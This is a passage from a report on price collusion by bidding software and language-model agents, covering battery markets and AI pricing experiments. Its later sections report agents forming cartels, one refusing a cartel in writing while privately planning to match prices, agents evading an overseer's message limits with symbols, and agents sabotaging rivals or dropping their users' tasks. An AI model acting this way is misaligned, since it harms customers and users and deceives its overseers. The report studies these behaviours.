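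The researchers retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. An agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't remember, and the threat of punishment won't deter an agent that ignores future profit. If collusion had kept bids high, the retrained agents should bid lower.

Some rose and others fell, and in the medium-demand setting they barely changed. The retrained agents were then put through the first test again. The punishment had disappeared in both low-demand settings, and the researchers count this as evidence of collusion.

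In the test of **best-response dynamics**, the generators started from the bids they had learned and took turns switching to whatever bid was most profitable against the others' current bids. In the example of the two carriers, the first would earn more by cutting its price from $1,600 to $1,599, the second would then go to $1,598, and they would continue until both earned almost nothing. In the low-demand settings, generators that switched also gained at first, and profits then generally fell below their starting level. This pattern did not appear in the medium-demand setting.

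| Setting, all with line limits | Did the others punish a deviator? | Did punishment disappear without memory and foresight? | Did profits rise and then fall under best responses? | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, costs of €1 to €40 | Yes, all three | Yes | Yes, in general | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Low demand, costs of €10 to €30 | Yes, two of three | Yes | Yes, for all four generators | Consistent with tacit collusion |
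| Medium demand, costs of €1 to €40 | No | There was none to remove | No | Market power alone |

The first test provides most of the evidence. The second did not produce the fall in bids that the researchers had expected. The disappearance of punishment adds little, because agents with almost no memory could hardly have reacted to an earlier price cut, whatever had kept their bids high. The third test can't distinguish genuine from spurious collusion, because agents that had never discovered undercutting would also gain at first and lose later.

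### Why bids stayed high without memory

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high bids mainly to the grid. Retraining the agents did not change the full transmission lines or the local shortages. A generator that customers can't do without earns more from a high bid in the current round, even if its bidding agent has no memory and gives no weight to future rounds. Demand and costs also stayed the same, so an agent could settle on a profitable bid without a record of past prices.

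The agents in the low-demand settings had therefore learned to punish. But their bids stayed about as high when they could no longer punish, so the experiment does not show that punishment added much to the price.

Market power may not fully explain the medium-demand results either. The agent that was forced to deviate earned more, and the others did not retaliate. A generator fully using its market power would already have been bidding that way, so some of the agents had probably not finished learning.

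Poor learning can therefore produce the same high price as tacit collusion or market power, as the carriers show. Both might charge $1,600 because each expects the other to respond to a price cut. One might charge it because the other's route is full, in which case it could ask for $2,600. Or their software might never have learned that $1,599 wins the job. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of language-model sellers, likewise argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to a price cut, which can't be determined from prices alone. The remedy also depends on the cause. A second power line would reduce a generator's market power, but it wouldn't fix software that had failed to learn a profitable bid.

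### What the simulation leaves out

The result in two of three settings can't tell us how often bidding agents collude, because the researchers chose the three most suspicious settings out of 18. They also adapted their grid from an earlier study, where it was designed so that strong collusion could arise. They appear to have trained the agents only once per setting, whereas Calvano and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sessions. Another training run might have produced agents that punish differently or not at all. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell and not conclusive.

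They argue that giving each agent only one number to choose made collusion harder for the agents to reach, because it ruled out more complex strategies. But it could also have made collusion easier, because agents with fewer options have fewer ways to fail to coordinate. In the 2020 pricing experiment, the profit gain fell from 85 to 70 per cent when the sellers could choose from 100 prices instead of 15.

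Demand, the generators' costs and the power lines stayed the same from round to round, so any change in price must have come from a generator's bid. The agents couldn't see each other's bids, but price cuts were easier to spot than in a real market, where a windy hour can lower prices just as a rival can. Customers also bought the same amount at any price. If some had used less when prices rose, as a data centre that moves its jobs would, high bids would have earned less.

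Training gave the agents another advantage, because each agent's critic, the part that estimates how good a bid was, could use information about the whole market. Once trained, the agents bid using only their own records and did not communicate, but they had learned to respond to one another using information that competing firms would normally keep private. The result is therefore weak evidence about firms that train their agents separately, and only data on real bids can show whether the pattern exists outside a simulation. Competitors that buy bidding software from the same vendor may come closer to the experiment's conditions.

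## Competitors that use the same bidding software

Rival firms that buy bidding software from the same company can end up bidding alike without ever contacting each other. Suppose two firms own a battery each, called North and South, in the same electricity market, and one supplier's software bids for both. The software could align their bids in four ways:

- With a *shared forecast*, it predicts a price spike at seven o'clock for both batteries, so both save their energy for it. If the forecast is wrong, both make the same mistake.
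- With *shared code*, the owners may supply their own forecasts, but the program turns similar forecasts into similar bids and revises them at the same moments.
- With *pooled data*, it uses one client's private information in another client's bid. If it knows that South is nearly empty, it can ask more for North's power.
- With a *joint objective*, it counts the profits of all its clients. It may hold back some of North's power because selling it would lower the price that South receives.

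Software that uses the same forecasts, code or pooled data for several owners may still choose the most profitable bid for each one. Software with a joint objective sometimes gives up one owner's profit to protect another's. Bids can look similar either way, so similarity doesn't prove a joint objective. A researcher has to work out what each owner gave up and who benefited. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, attempted this for grid batteries in Australia.

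### Higher bills at the same average price

A software supplier shared by competitors can hurt customers even if its software bids in each battery owner's interest. Eschenbaum shows this with a model that builds on work by Joseph Harrington and Juan Ortner. In the model, if fewer suppliers bid on behalf of the same batteries, the average price stays the same, but the price follows scarcity more closely because more of the bids depend on the same estimate.

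In an invented example, customers use 100 MWh in a quiet hour and 200 MWh in an hour when supply is tight. With many suppliers, the prices are $80 and $120 per MWh, and customers pay $8,000 + $24,000 = $32,000. With one supplier, the prices are $60 and $140. The average of the two prices is still $100, but customers pay $6,000 + $28,000 = $34,000, because the price is higher in the hour when they use twice as much power and lower in the other.

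### Which software bids for which battery

Batteries set the price in Australia's main electricity market in 36 per cent of intervals in the June quarter of 2026, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, according to RenewEconomy's *Wholesale power prices plunge as renewables surge*. Software makes most of the changes to batteries' bids, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026).

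A battery's offer to sell divides its capacity among up to ten price bands. The owner must set the band prices the day before, but can move capacity between bands until shortly before the market clears. Moving 20 MW from a $100 band to a $5,000 band keeps that power off the market except in the most extreme conditions.

Eschenbaum studied 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. The market operator doesn't record whose software they use, so he searched company filings and owners' public statements, and looked for hardware that usually comes with particular software. He linked 42 of the batteries to 11 software suppliers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 batteries and Fluence's Mosaic ran ten. Together, the two systems controlled about two-thirds of the capacity whose software supplier is known.

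Some of these links are uncertain. Eschenbaum's full list contains 48 linked units, and he rates 18 of the links as only "probable", including those for half of the 14 batteries he assigns to Autobidder. He also couldn't see whether an owner changed supplier during the study.

Batteries with the same software tended to revise their bids at the same times. From July 2025, the correlation in timing between batteries in the same region was 0.35 for pairs with the same software supplier and 0.04 for pairs with different suppliers, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. Shared code could easily explain this even if the batteries had no joint objective, so Eschenbaum needed a test for one.

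### Whose profit did the bid protect?

A battery that holds back power may simply be saving it for later. If the price is $130 now and has an equal chance of being $100 or $200 in an hour, waiting is worth $150 per MWh on average. The test has to allow for this, and it has four steps:

1. Eschenbaum estimates what stored energy is worth to each battery in each interval. He works backwards from ten in the evening, using prices and market conditions from the previous 90 days.
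2. He changes one battery's bid. Some of the capacity offered just above the market price moves down to the band where the market cleared, so the battery sells more.
3. He clears the market again with an open-source copy of the operator's system. When he left all bids unchanged, the copy's price was typically within five cents of the official one.
4. He calculates how the change would have affected the owner's profit and the profits of other firms whose batteries use the same software. Both figures include the value of any energy left in the batteries.

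The first step solves this equation for every interval:

value of stored energy now = the highest achievable total of (profit in this interval + expected value of the energy left afterwards)

The *conduct parameter*, λ, measures how much weight a bid gives to the profits of the supplier's other clients. At 0, only the owner's profit counts. At 1, a dollar earned by another client counts as much as a dollar earned by the owner. The original bid makes sense if, for every change that Eschenbaum tries,

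owner's gain + λ × change in the other clients' profits ≤ 0

on average, given what the bidder knew. For example, a changed bid might have earned North's owner $100 but cost South's owner $150. If λ is 0, the total is $100, so software that served only North's owner should have made the change. If λ is 1, the total is −$50, and leaving the bid alone makes sense. Any λ of two-thirds or more would explain the original bid.

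Eschenbaum applied the test to 49,481 changed bids between 4 pm and 10 pm, when batteries have the most influence on prices. He then looked for the λ between 0 and 1 that left the smallest unexplained gains, squaring each gain so that large ones counted more. Only Autobidder and Mosaic had enough clients with different owners in the same region, so the results cover 12 batteries on Autobidder and seven on Mosaic.

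### A threshold near 30 per cent

For both systems, the best-fitting λ was usually 1 and rarely much below it. But counting the other clients' profits clearly improved the explanation only when the supplier's software controlled about 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity near the margin (capacity offered within one price band of the market price). Below 30 per cent, the improvement was close to zero. Above 70 per cent, a single owner usually held most of the supplier's capacity, so there were too few cases to test.

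The shares exclude gas and hydro plants, so a supplier with 40 per cent of the battery capacity near the margin may have a much smaller share of all the power on offer. The pattern would also be hidden in ownership figures, because 83 per cent of the profit that the original bids protected at other batteries with the same software went to different firms.

Eschenbaum interprets the jump at 30 per cent as a real threshold because his sample below it was large enough to detect an improvement as big as the one above it. However, a supplier with a small share has less of its clients' profit to protect, so a joint objective should produce a smaller improvement, which his test could have missed. He doesn't identify anything in the software that would take effect at 30 per cent.

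A λ of 1 shows that giving the other clients' profits full weight fits the data better than giving them no weight, but not that the software reliably maximises its clients' joint profit. For Autobidder, counting the other clients' profits in full removed between 14 and 28 per cent of the squared unexplained gains in the 30-to-70 range, and most of the apparently missed profit remained unexplained.

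The effect on prices was small in most intervals. The most profitable change for the owner would typically have lowered the regional price by 1.28 Australian dollars (A$) per MWh, about 1 per cent of the usual price in the tested intervals. In a tenth of cases, it would have lowered the price by more than A$6 per MWh. Eschenbaum estimates that customers pay about A$5.5 million extra a year, A$3.1 million of it because of Autobidder and A$2.4 million because of Mosaic.

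He considers this estimate conservative, since he changed only one owner's bid at a time and the number of batteries is growing. But the estimate leaves out the effect on prices later in the evening. Energy that North sells at six o'clock is no longer available at eight, which could push up the price then. Customers might therefore save less than A$5.5 million if the software served each owner separately.

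### Could something else explain the bids?

Any fall in price reduces the revenue of every battery selling at the time, whatever software it uses. Eschenbaum therefore built 500 placebo groups from batteries with other suppliers, matched to the real groups by number and capacity. If the bids reflected only a general interest in high prices, the placebo groups should have explained them about as well as the real ones. None did, for either system, which is the best evidence that the supplier matters.

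Ordinary market power isn't enough to explain the result either. Research from Columbia Business School finds that batteries can influence prices in their own favour without help from rivals. But Eschenbaum's measure of the owner's gain already includes the effect of a lower price on all the owner's batteries in the region.

The test could also be misleading because a bid that looks foolish at the actual price may have been sensible when the software sent it. If this explained the effect, the effect should be strongest for early bids. Eschenbaum instead found it mainly in bids sent within 15 minutes of the market clearing, and not at all in bids sent more than an hour ahead.

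Hidden costs, such as wear, warranty limits or private contracts, are harder to rule out, and they might make an owner reluctant to sell. Eschenbaum divided the 30-to-70 range into four bands for each system and calculated what constant hidden cost would explain the bids as well as λ does. No constant cost would do so in two of Autobidder's bands. In the other six bands, the required cost ranged from A$8 to A$59 per MWh. He compares these figures with A$11, the most that his estimates of stored-energy value moved when he changed the settings of the calculation. But A$11 is not an estimate of what wear or a warranty costs, so a hidden cost of A$15 or A$16 remains possible. He also concludes that the required cost exceeds A$11 in every band, although his figure for one of Mosaic's bands is A$8.

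A shared forecasting error could produce a similar pattern. If one supplier's software expects too high a price at eight o'clock, all its clients will hold back too much power at six. They will all seem to pass up a profit at once, which could look like mutual protection. The placebo groups wouldn't share the error because they use other software. The timing of bids doesn't rule out such an error, since even a bid sent ten minutes ahead depends on a forecast for the rest of the evening.

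Clients of the same supplier may have other ties too. Eschenbaum lists two units at the Melbourne Renewable Energy Hub under Equis and a third under SEC Energy, so these firms share a site as well as a supplier. He worked from public data, but only the code and its instructions could show directly whether either system has a joint objective.

### More information, better use and closer bids

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began to publish how full each region's batteries had been in the latest five-minute interval, as well as the previous day's energy levels for individual batteries. Until then, competitors had to infer these from prices and output.

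Owners' bids improved after the reform. Before it, a different energy bid would have earned the owner at least A$1 more in 21.7 per cent of the sampled cases, compared with 8.8 per cent afterwards. The earlier period covers only April to June, so the change of season may explain part of the improvement.

Within a region, batteries with the same software supplier also began to revise their bids at more similar times. The correlation in timing rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for these batteries, while it stayed near 0.04 for batteries with different suppliers. The correlation in bid levels stayed at 0.37 for batteries with the same supplier in the same region but fell for other pairs, so it increased only relative to those pairs.

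The benefit and the alignment both come from the published figures. When the figures show that the region's batteries are nearly empty, North's software can save energy for the hour when customers need it most. South's software receives the same figures at the same time and responds in the same way. Publishing the figures later would probably weaken both effects.

### The suppliers' and regulator's positions

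Neither supplier appears to have replied publicly to the study, but both had already described their roles to the regulator. Tesla's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) states that owners configure Autobidder to suit their own business objectives and risk preferences. Fluence emphasised in its submission to the same review (2026) that it neither owns projects nor takes part in the market.

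Modo Energy (2025), which analyses battery markets, found that batteries with the same bidding software can have very different financial results. This gives some support to the view that owners matter. But an owner's settings don't show whether the program also takes other clients' profits into account, and Eschenbaum expects owners to override individual bids only rarely.

A supplier could have a financial reason to take those profits into account. Eschenbaum describes revenue sharing as Tesla's standard arrangement for Autobidder. If a supplier received 10 per cent of what each client earned, a bid that made North's owner $100 and cost South's owner $150 would leave the supplier $5 worse off. This gives a supplier a motive but doesn't show that Tesla acted on it.

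Competition between software suppliers might limit the problem. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* argues that bidding software has relatively low barriers to entry, so an unhappy owner can switch to another supplier. But North's owner also benefits when the software holds back South's power, so it may not want to switch even if it discovers what the software is doing.

The Australian regulator published its bulletin in the same month as the study and doesn't mention the study. The regulator expects software suppliers to prepare each client's bids independently, according to that client's equipment, constraints and commercial aims. It also sees a higher risk in systems that send bids to the market operator before the owner can check or adjust them. The guidance isn't binding, and an owner's check may not reveal that the software is pursuing a joint objective. North's owner would see a plausible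 bid for North, but not the effect on South that made the software choose it. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) had asked the regulator itself to monitor automated bids for implicit collusion, which is closer to Eschenbaum's approach.

### Petrol stations, rented homes and computing power

Eschenbaum reports that Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that prices rose when competing German petrol stations adopted pricing software. The rise alone doesn't establish the cause, which could be a common software supplier or separate programs that learned not to undercut each other.

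Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2026) applied a conduct test to rental housing and concluded that a shared pricing program took competitors' profits into account. They could compare landlords who adopted the software at different times, but had to estimate how tenants respond to rents. Eschenbaum could see every bid and recalculate how the market cleared, but had no period without the software for comparison. Because the two studies used different methods in different markets, together they make a joint objective more plausible, though neither proves what a particular program does.

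Nobody appears to have tested for this in the market for computing power, so any parallel with batteries is an inference. A broker that set rental rates for several cloud companies could be in the same position as a supplier of battery software. It would know how many idle processors each client had, and if it were paid by commission, it would earn more when their combined revenue rose. Its share of the processors available at the time would matter more than its share of all processors. For example, a broker that handled a tenth of all H100s might set the price for 40 per cent of the idle ones.

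A price index could act as a shared signal or become part of a shared rule, although it can't have a joint objective because it has no clients and sets no rates. Suppose an index consists of three companies' posted rates, and each company separately tells its agent to charge 1 per cent more than yesterday's index. An index that starts at $2.00 an hour will reach about $2.70 after 30 days, without any agreement between the companies. Customers leaving for cheaper sellers would eventually stop the rise, but only if other sellers had spare processors.

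Such a pattern would be harder to investigate than the Australian one. There would be no public bids and no auction, so an economist who suspected a broker could not test the suspicion by rerunning the auction with different bids.

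## Language-model agents as rival sellers

The Q-learning programs in the 2020 pricing experiment took about 850,000 periods to settle, and they could signal to each other only by changing a price. A language model has been trained on text about price wars and cartels before it sets its first price. If it can send messages, it can also propose a minimum price in words. Before the first job of the day, the two carriers' agents in the load-shifting deal could agree not to charge less than $1,600.

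An agreement in words is explicit collusion, and a transcript can show it. When agents that can't talk to each other charge high prices, they may be colluding tacitly, or they may have another reason, such as misjudging the market or following a crude rule of thumb.

### Two sellers that could not talk

Research on the question began with Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, who took the market from the 2020 experiment and let GPT-4 set the prices. Suppose each unit costs a seller $1. If the seller charges p and its rival charges r, it sells this many units:

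100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither seller. Competition would lead both sellers to charge about $1.47 and earn about $22 each per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92 and earn $34 on each product. But if two separate sellers charged the monopoly price and one cut its price to $1.60, it would earn $41 and leave its rival with $17.

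The two agents played 300 periods per run. Each saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the second reminded it that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. A manager could write either sentence without thinking about collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, they were much higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and the two sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's.

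One possible reason is that the agents worried about price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then restarted the runs from an early period, replacing an agent's notes with a warning against price wars, and the agent set substantially higher prices. Such a worry can therefore raise prices, but it may explain only part of the original result, because the agents rarely wrote about price wars.

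Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of several goods to supply, and they divided the market among themselves. Two cloud companies could do the same if one concentrated on H100s and the other on B200s. But firms also specialise when their costs differ, so specialisation alone doesn't prove collusion.

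### Would a rival punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues found that when one seller cut its price, the other tended to follow for several periods, which is consistent with punishment. But a seller that cares only about its current profit also partly follows a cut. In this market, it would lower its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar its rival cut.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Hieu Tran and Hong Yu directly tested how a seller reacts to a rival's price cut. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent, and compared the other seller's next price in the two versions. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will also charge $1.63.

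OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with the first version of the 2024 instructions, matched such cuts in full, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched 37 per cent of the cut. Yet only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and the average profit was 14 per cent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2. Both results could be right, because a price can be above the competitive level without being close to a cartel's, but eight sessions are too few to show how often GPT-5.2 reaches cartel-like prices.

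The smaller models more often set high prices without colluding. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, which should have made a seller's price ten times higher. In six of seven set-ups with freely downloadable models, the new price was too low or too high. The sellers were apparently reacting to the size of the numbers rather than to their rival.

The agents' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and the downloadable models did so in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. This weakens the 2024 study's evidence from notes, but not the finding that changing a note can change the price.

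### What training teaches a seller

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that earned more profit more likely in future. What the main model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned depended on its training partner:

- Against copies of itself, it learned to add about 50 cents to its cost. This was close to the competitive price, and it ignored what its rival charged.
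- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. It never learned to answer a price cut, because this rival never cut first.
- Against a rival that undercut it in about half the periods, it learned to match each cut.

The researchers then paired agents from the second and third groups with copies of themselves. Both kinds of pair could settle at about $2, twice their cost, and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit, so it was impossible to tell them apart by price. In pairs from the second group, the sellers were simply pricing high, since either could cut its price by 10 per cent and earn more without the other responding.

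In the third group, four of nine training runs produced pairs in which the rival matched the price cut and the seller that had cut its price lost money. This is tacit collusion, but a weak form, because cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. In three other runs, prices stayed high but a 10 per cent cut was profitable. In the last two, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

No language model in the study discovered on its own the harsher punishment that would have deterred the undercutting rival. The models hardly ever tried it, so training had no chance to reward it. When the researchers forced some price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, but mostly only in situations similar to those where the researchers had forced them.

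The four runs matter for competing firms that buy the same software. A supplier might train an agent only to cope with a rival that undercuts it, without intending collusion. If two competitors used that agent, each would match the other's price cuts, so neither would gain much from undercutting. But the runs used very small models in a market with two sellers, and larger models may learn to behave differently.

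### A private channel between sellers

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which sellers could write to each other. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without, then varied the model and the pressure on the sellers.

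| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages and pressure to keep margins high | $96.26 | $378 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages, in the comparison of models | $91.44 | $603 |
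| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with messages | $88.63 | $536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with messages | $89.37 | $638 |

Sellers that could write to each other colluded explicitly but not very successfully. They made more attempts to coordinate than sellers that could not, asked for higher prices and moved their asking prices closer together. But the uncertainty ranges for the average trade price overlap, so the effect on what buyers paid is unclear. These sellers also seem to have made fewer sales. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 40 deals with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150.

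The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five sellers and five buyers that each want one deal, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. A trade at $92 could therefore result from hard bargaining as easily as from collusion.

Pressure from management had the clearest effect. A message from the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades, and that they would be "decommissioned" if their margins were poor. A seller that took this seriously would ask for more whatever its rivals did, so collusion isn't needed to explain the price of $96. These sellers got a higher price per deal but a lower total profit than GPT-4.1 sellers without messages, which shows how a badly chosen target can backfire.

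The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages. When it found clear collusion, it cut all later messages to five characters. Prices fell, but some sellers went on signalling with symbols such as a downward arrow. When the chief executive's message and the overseer were both present, prices stayed at about $96. Agents might also hide messages in innocent-looking text, which could be much harder for an overseer to spot.

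Newer models reached an agreement quickly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents played a pricing game in which each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent had argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

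Without the channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competitors that sell the same product also match prices when they compete hard. The company doesn't report how far the price was above cost, how the other agents responded when one cut its price, or how long the explicit price floors lasted.

Agents can also offer to collude without forming a working cartel. Tran and Yu let language models that traded a financial asset send one message per period. Most messages from the model Qwen3-8B proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a trader that deviated from the plan. When a trader did deviate, the others didn't respond.

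### Cartels among vending machines

The start-up Andon Labs tests models in a longer simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic version, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and handles stock, prices and suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other.

In a round reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, according to Inc., and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. Later models had mixed results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it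 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. Both models can therefore form cartels, but the evidence that Fable 5 does so more often is weaker, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

*Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, NeuronFeed's summary of the tests, reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". In another case, the model refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A monitor that read only the emails would have recorded a refusal. The plan could have led to tacit collusion or to ordinary price matching, depending on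 whether the competitors feared that a price cut would draw a response.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena, where all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it dropped its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other two.

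According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the basic version, in which it had no rivals. Some reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), use that figure to rank it first in the competition.

These agreements were explicit, even though the agents broke them. Breaking an agreement may not help customers much. By charging $2.14, Sol could take sales from the others while saving its customers one cent on the cartel price. Customers would gain more only if the others responded with larger price cuts.

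The rules of the contest may encourage both the deals and the cheating. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Arena instructions that threaten less profitable agents with shutdown. If the July agents received similar instructions, each had to finish ahead of the others, and a cartel that made all three equally rich would not have helped any of them do that. Firms usually care more about their own profit than about their rank. They also don't close after a year, so they have more to lose from a broken agreement.

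### Offers of a secret advantage

The agents in the vending-machine tests already had email. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether an agent would accept a private channel if offered one. It used two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and one about harvesting apples beside a polluted river. An agent could accept a secret channel to one other player or a secret hint for the pair. The offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse it without penalty.

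Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. A tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed, which blocked many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel every time, but only 30 per cent of its acceptances led to an alliance, mainly because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused.

When the offer no longer called the tools unfair, Qwen2.5-72B, the other model that had refused, accepted the channel in 58 per cent of cases and the hint in 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel in 100 per cent and the hint in 49 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also turned down fair tools that were open to every player, so its earlier refusals don't show that it recognised unfair tools.

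Instructions affected some models more than others. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted the channel every time. Neither game has prices or customers, so these rates don't predict how often sellers would collude, but they suggest that a firm can't rely on a model to refuse a channel to its competitors, especially if the supplier calls it something like a "shared planning service".

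### Sabotage and truces

Agents with conflicting goals may also attack each other. In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents locked one another out of their accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their code as a rival's.

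The company ran 120 episodes for each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Even so, the stronger Mythos-class agents often locked out the others before making peace. In successful truces, agents explained their instructions to each other, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

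Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between the three languages instead. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. When it won, the others gave up the task their users had set them.

This was a dispute over shared code, with no prices or customers, so it isn't evidence of collusion. But the ability to see a rival's point of view and negotiate an end to a damaging fight could also help sellers' agents end a price war, which would benefit the sellers at their customers' expense. An agent that gives up its user's goal to keep an agreement with its rivals is a different problem, because its own user loses too.

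### Have the objections been answered?

The most obvious objection is that the researchers' instructions prompt the collusion. Fish and colleagues largely answer this, because both versions of their instructions led to high prices without mentioning cartels or threatening the agent, although the wording did affect how high the prices went. The objection is stronger against the Arena, which includes a shutdown threat, and against the double auction with pressure from the chief executive.

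Many of the tests also involve only two sellers, the easiest number for tacit collusion, so their results may not hold with more sellers. Anthropic found explicit agreements with up to eight agents that could talk to each other, but the penny matching doesn't show whether more than two sellers would collude without talking.

The sellers in these tests are often copies of one model, which may make agreement easier. Tran and Yu cite work by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion among agents that differ from one another. Similar agents may also break an agreement together. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other, they all chose the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and ended up worse off. The Arena shows that agents from different companies can also make agreements, though these didn't last long.

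The agents may know the stakes are not real, an objection nobody has yet answered. Fable 5's remark about price-fixing "even in a simulation" shows that it had at least considered the possibility. An agent may collude more freely than it would in a real market if it believes nobody can be harmed, or behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

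Data from real markets could help. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. But a tool that advises a manager differs from an agent that sets prices alone, and outside researchers would not normally see the system's instructions or messages.

### Computing power, bandwidth and electricity

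None of these experiments had language models compete to sell computing power, bandwidth or electricity. The sellers offered an unnamed product, an unspecified metal or snacks and drinks. In the closest test at Anthropic, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth, and nobody set a price. With no other way to coordinate, the agents congested the system by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

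Other work covers parts of the problem. Yao and colleagues showed that language models can follow a plan to hold down the price of a shared link, but the models were buyers, and the researchers gave them the plan. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated rival electricity generators, but their generators used trained bidding policies that couldn't send messages.

The results of the 2020 and 2024 pricing experiments might not carry over to these markets, because sellers in the experiments could always serve another customer. A cloud company with no idle processors, or a generator whose power line is full, gains nothing from undercutting its rivals, so its price may be high without any collusion. When capacity is plentiful, unused hours can't be sold later, which gives each seller a stronger reason to undercut an agreed price floor.

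Secret contracts would make tacit collusion harder in the market for computing power, but language models could get around this by telling each other their prices. They may also have a legitimate reason to communicate. Carriers already buy capacity from one another, so an agent negotiating a fibre lease with a competitor has a channel for communicating with it. In the double auction, the researchers had to add such a channel.

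## When coordination is unlawful and who answers for it

A carrier that leases fibre from a competitor has to discuss the lease's price and capacity with it, but the two may not discuss what they will charge everyone else. Whether coordination is lawful depends mainly on how the firms came to act alike. A $1,600 price in the load-shifting deal could therefore be legal or criminal, depending on how the two rival carriers arrived at it.

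### Agreement, contact and adaptation

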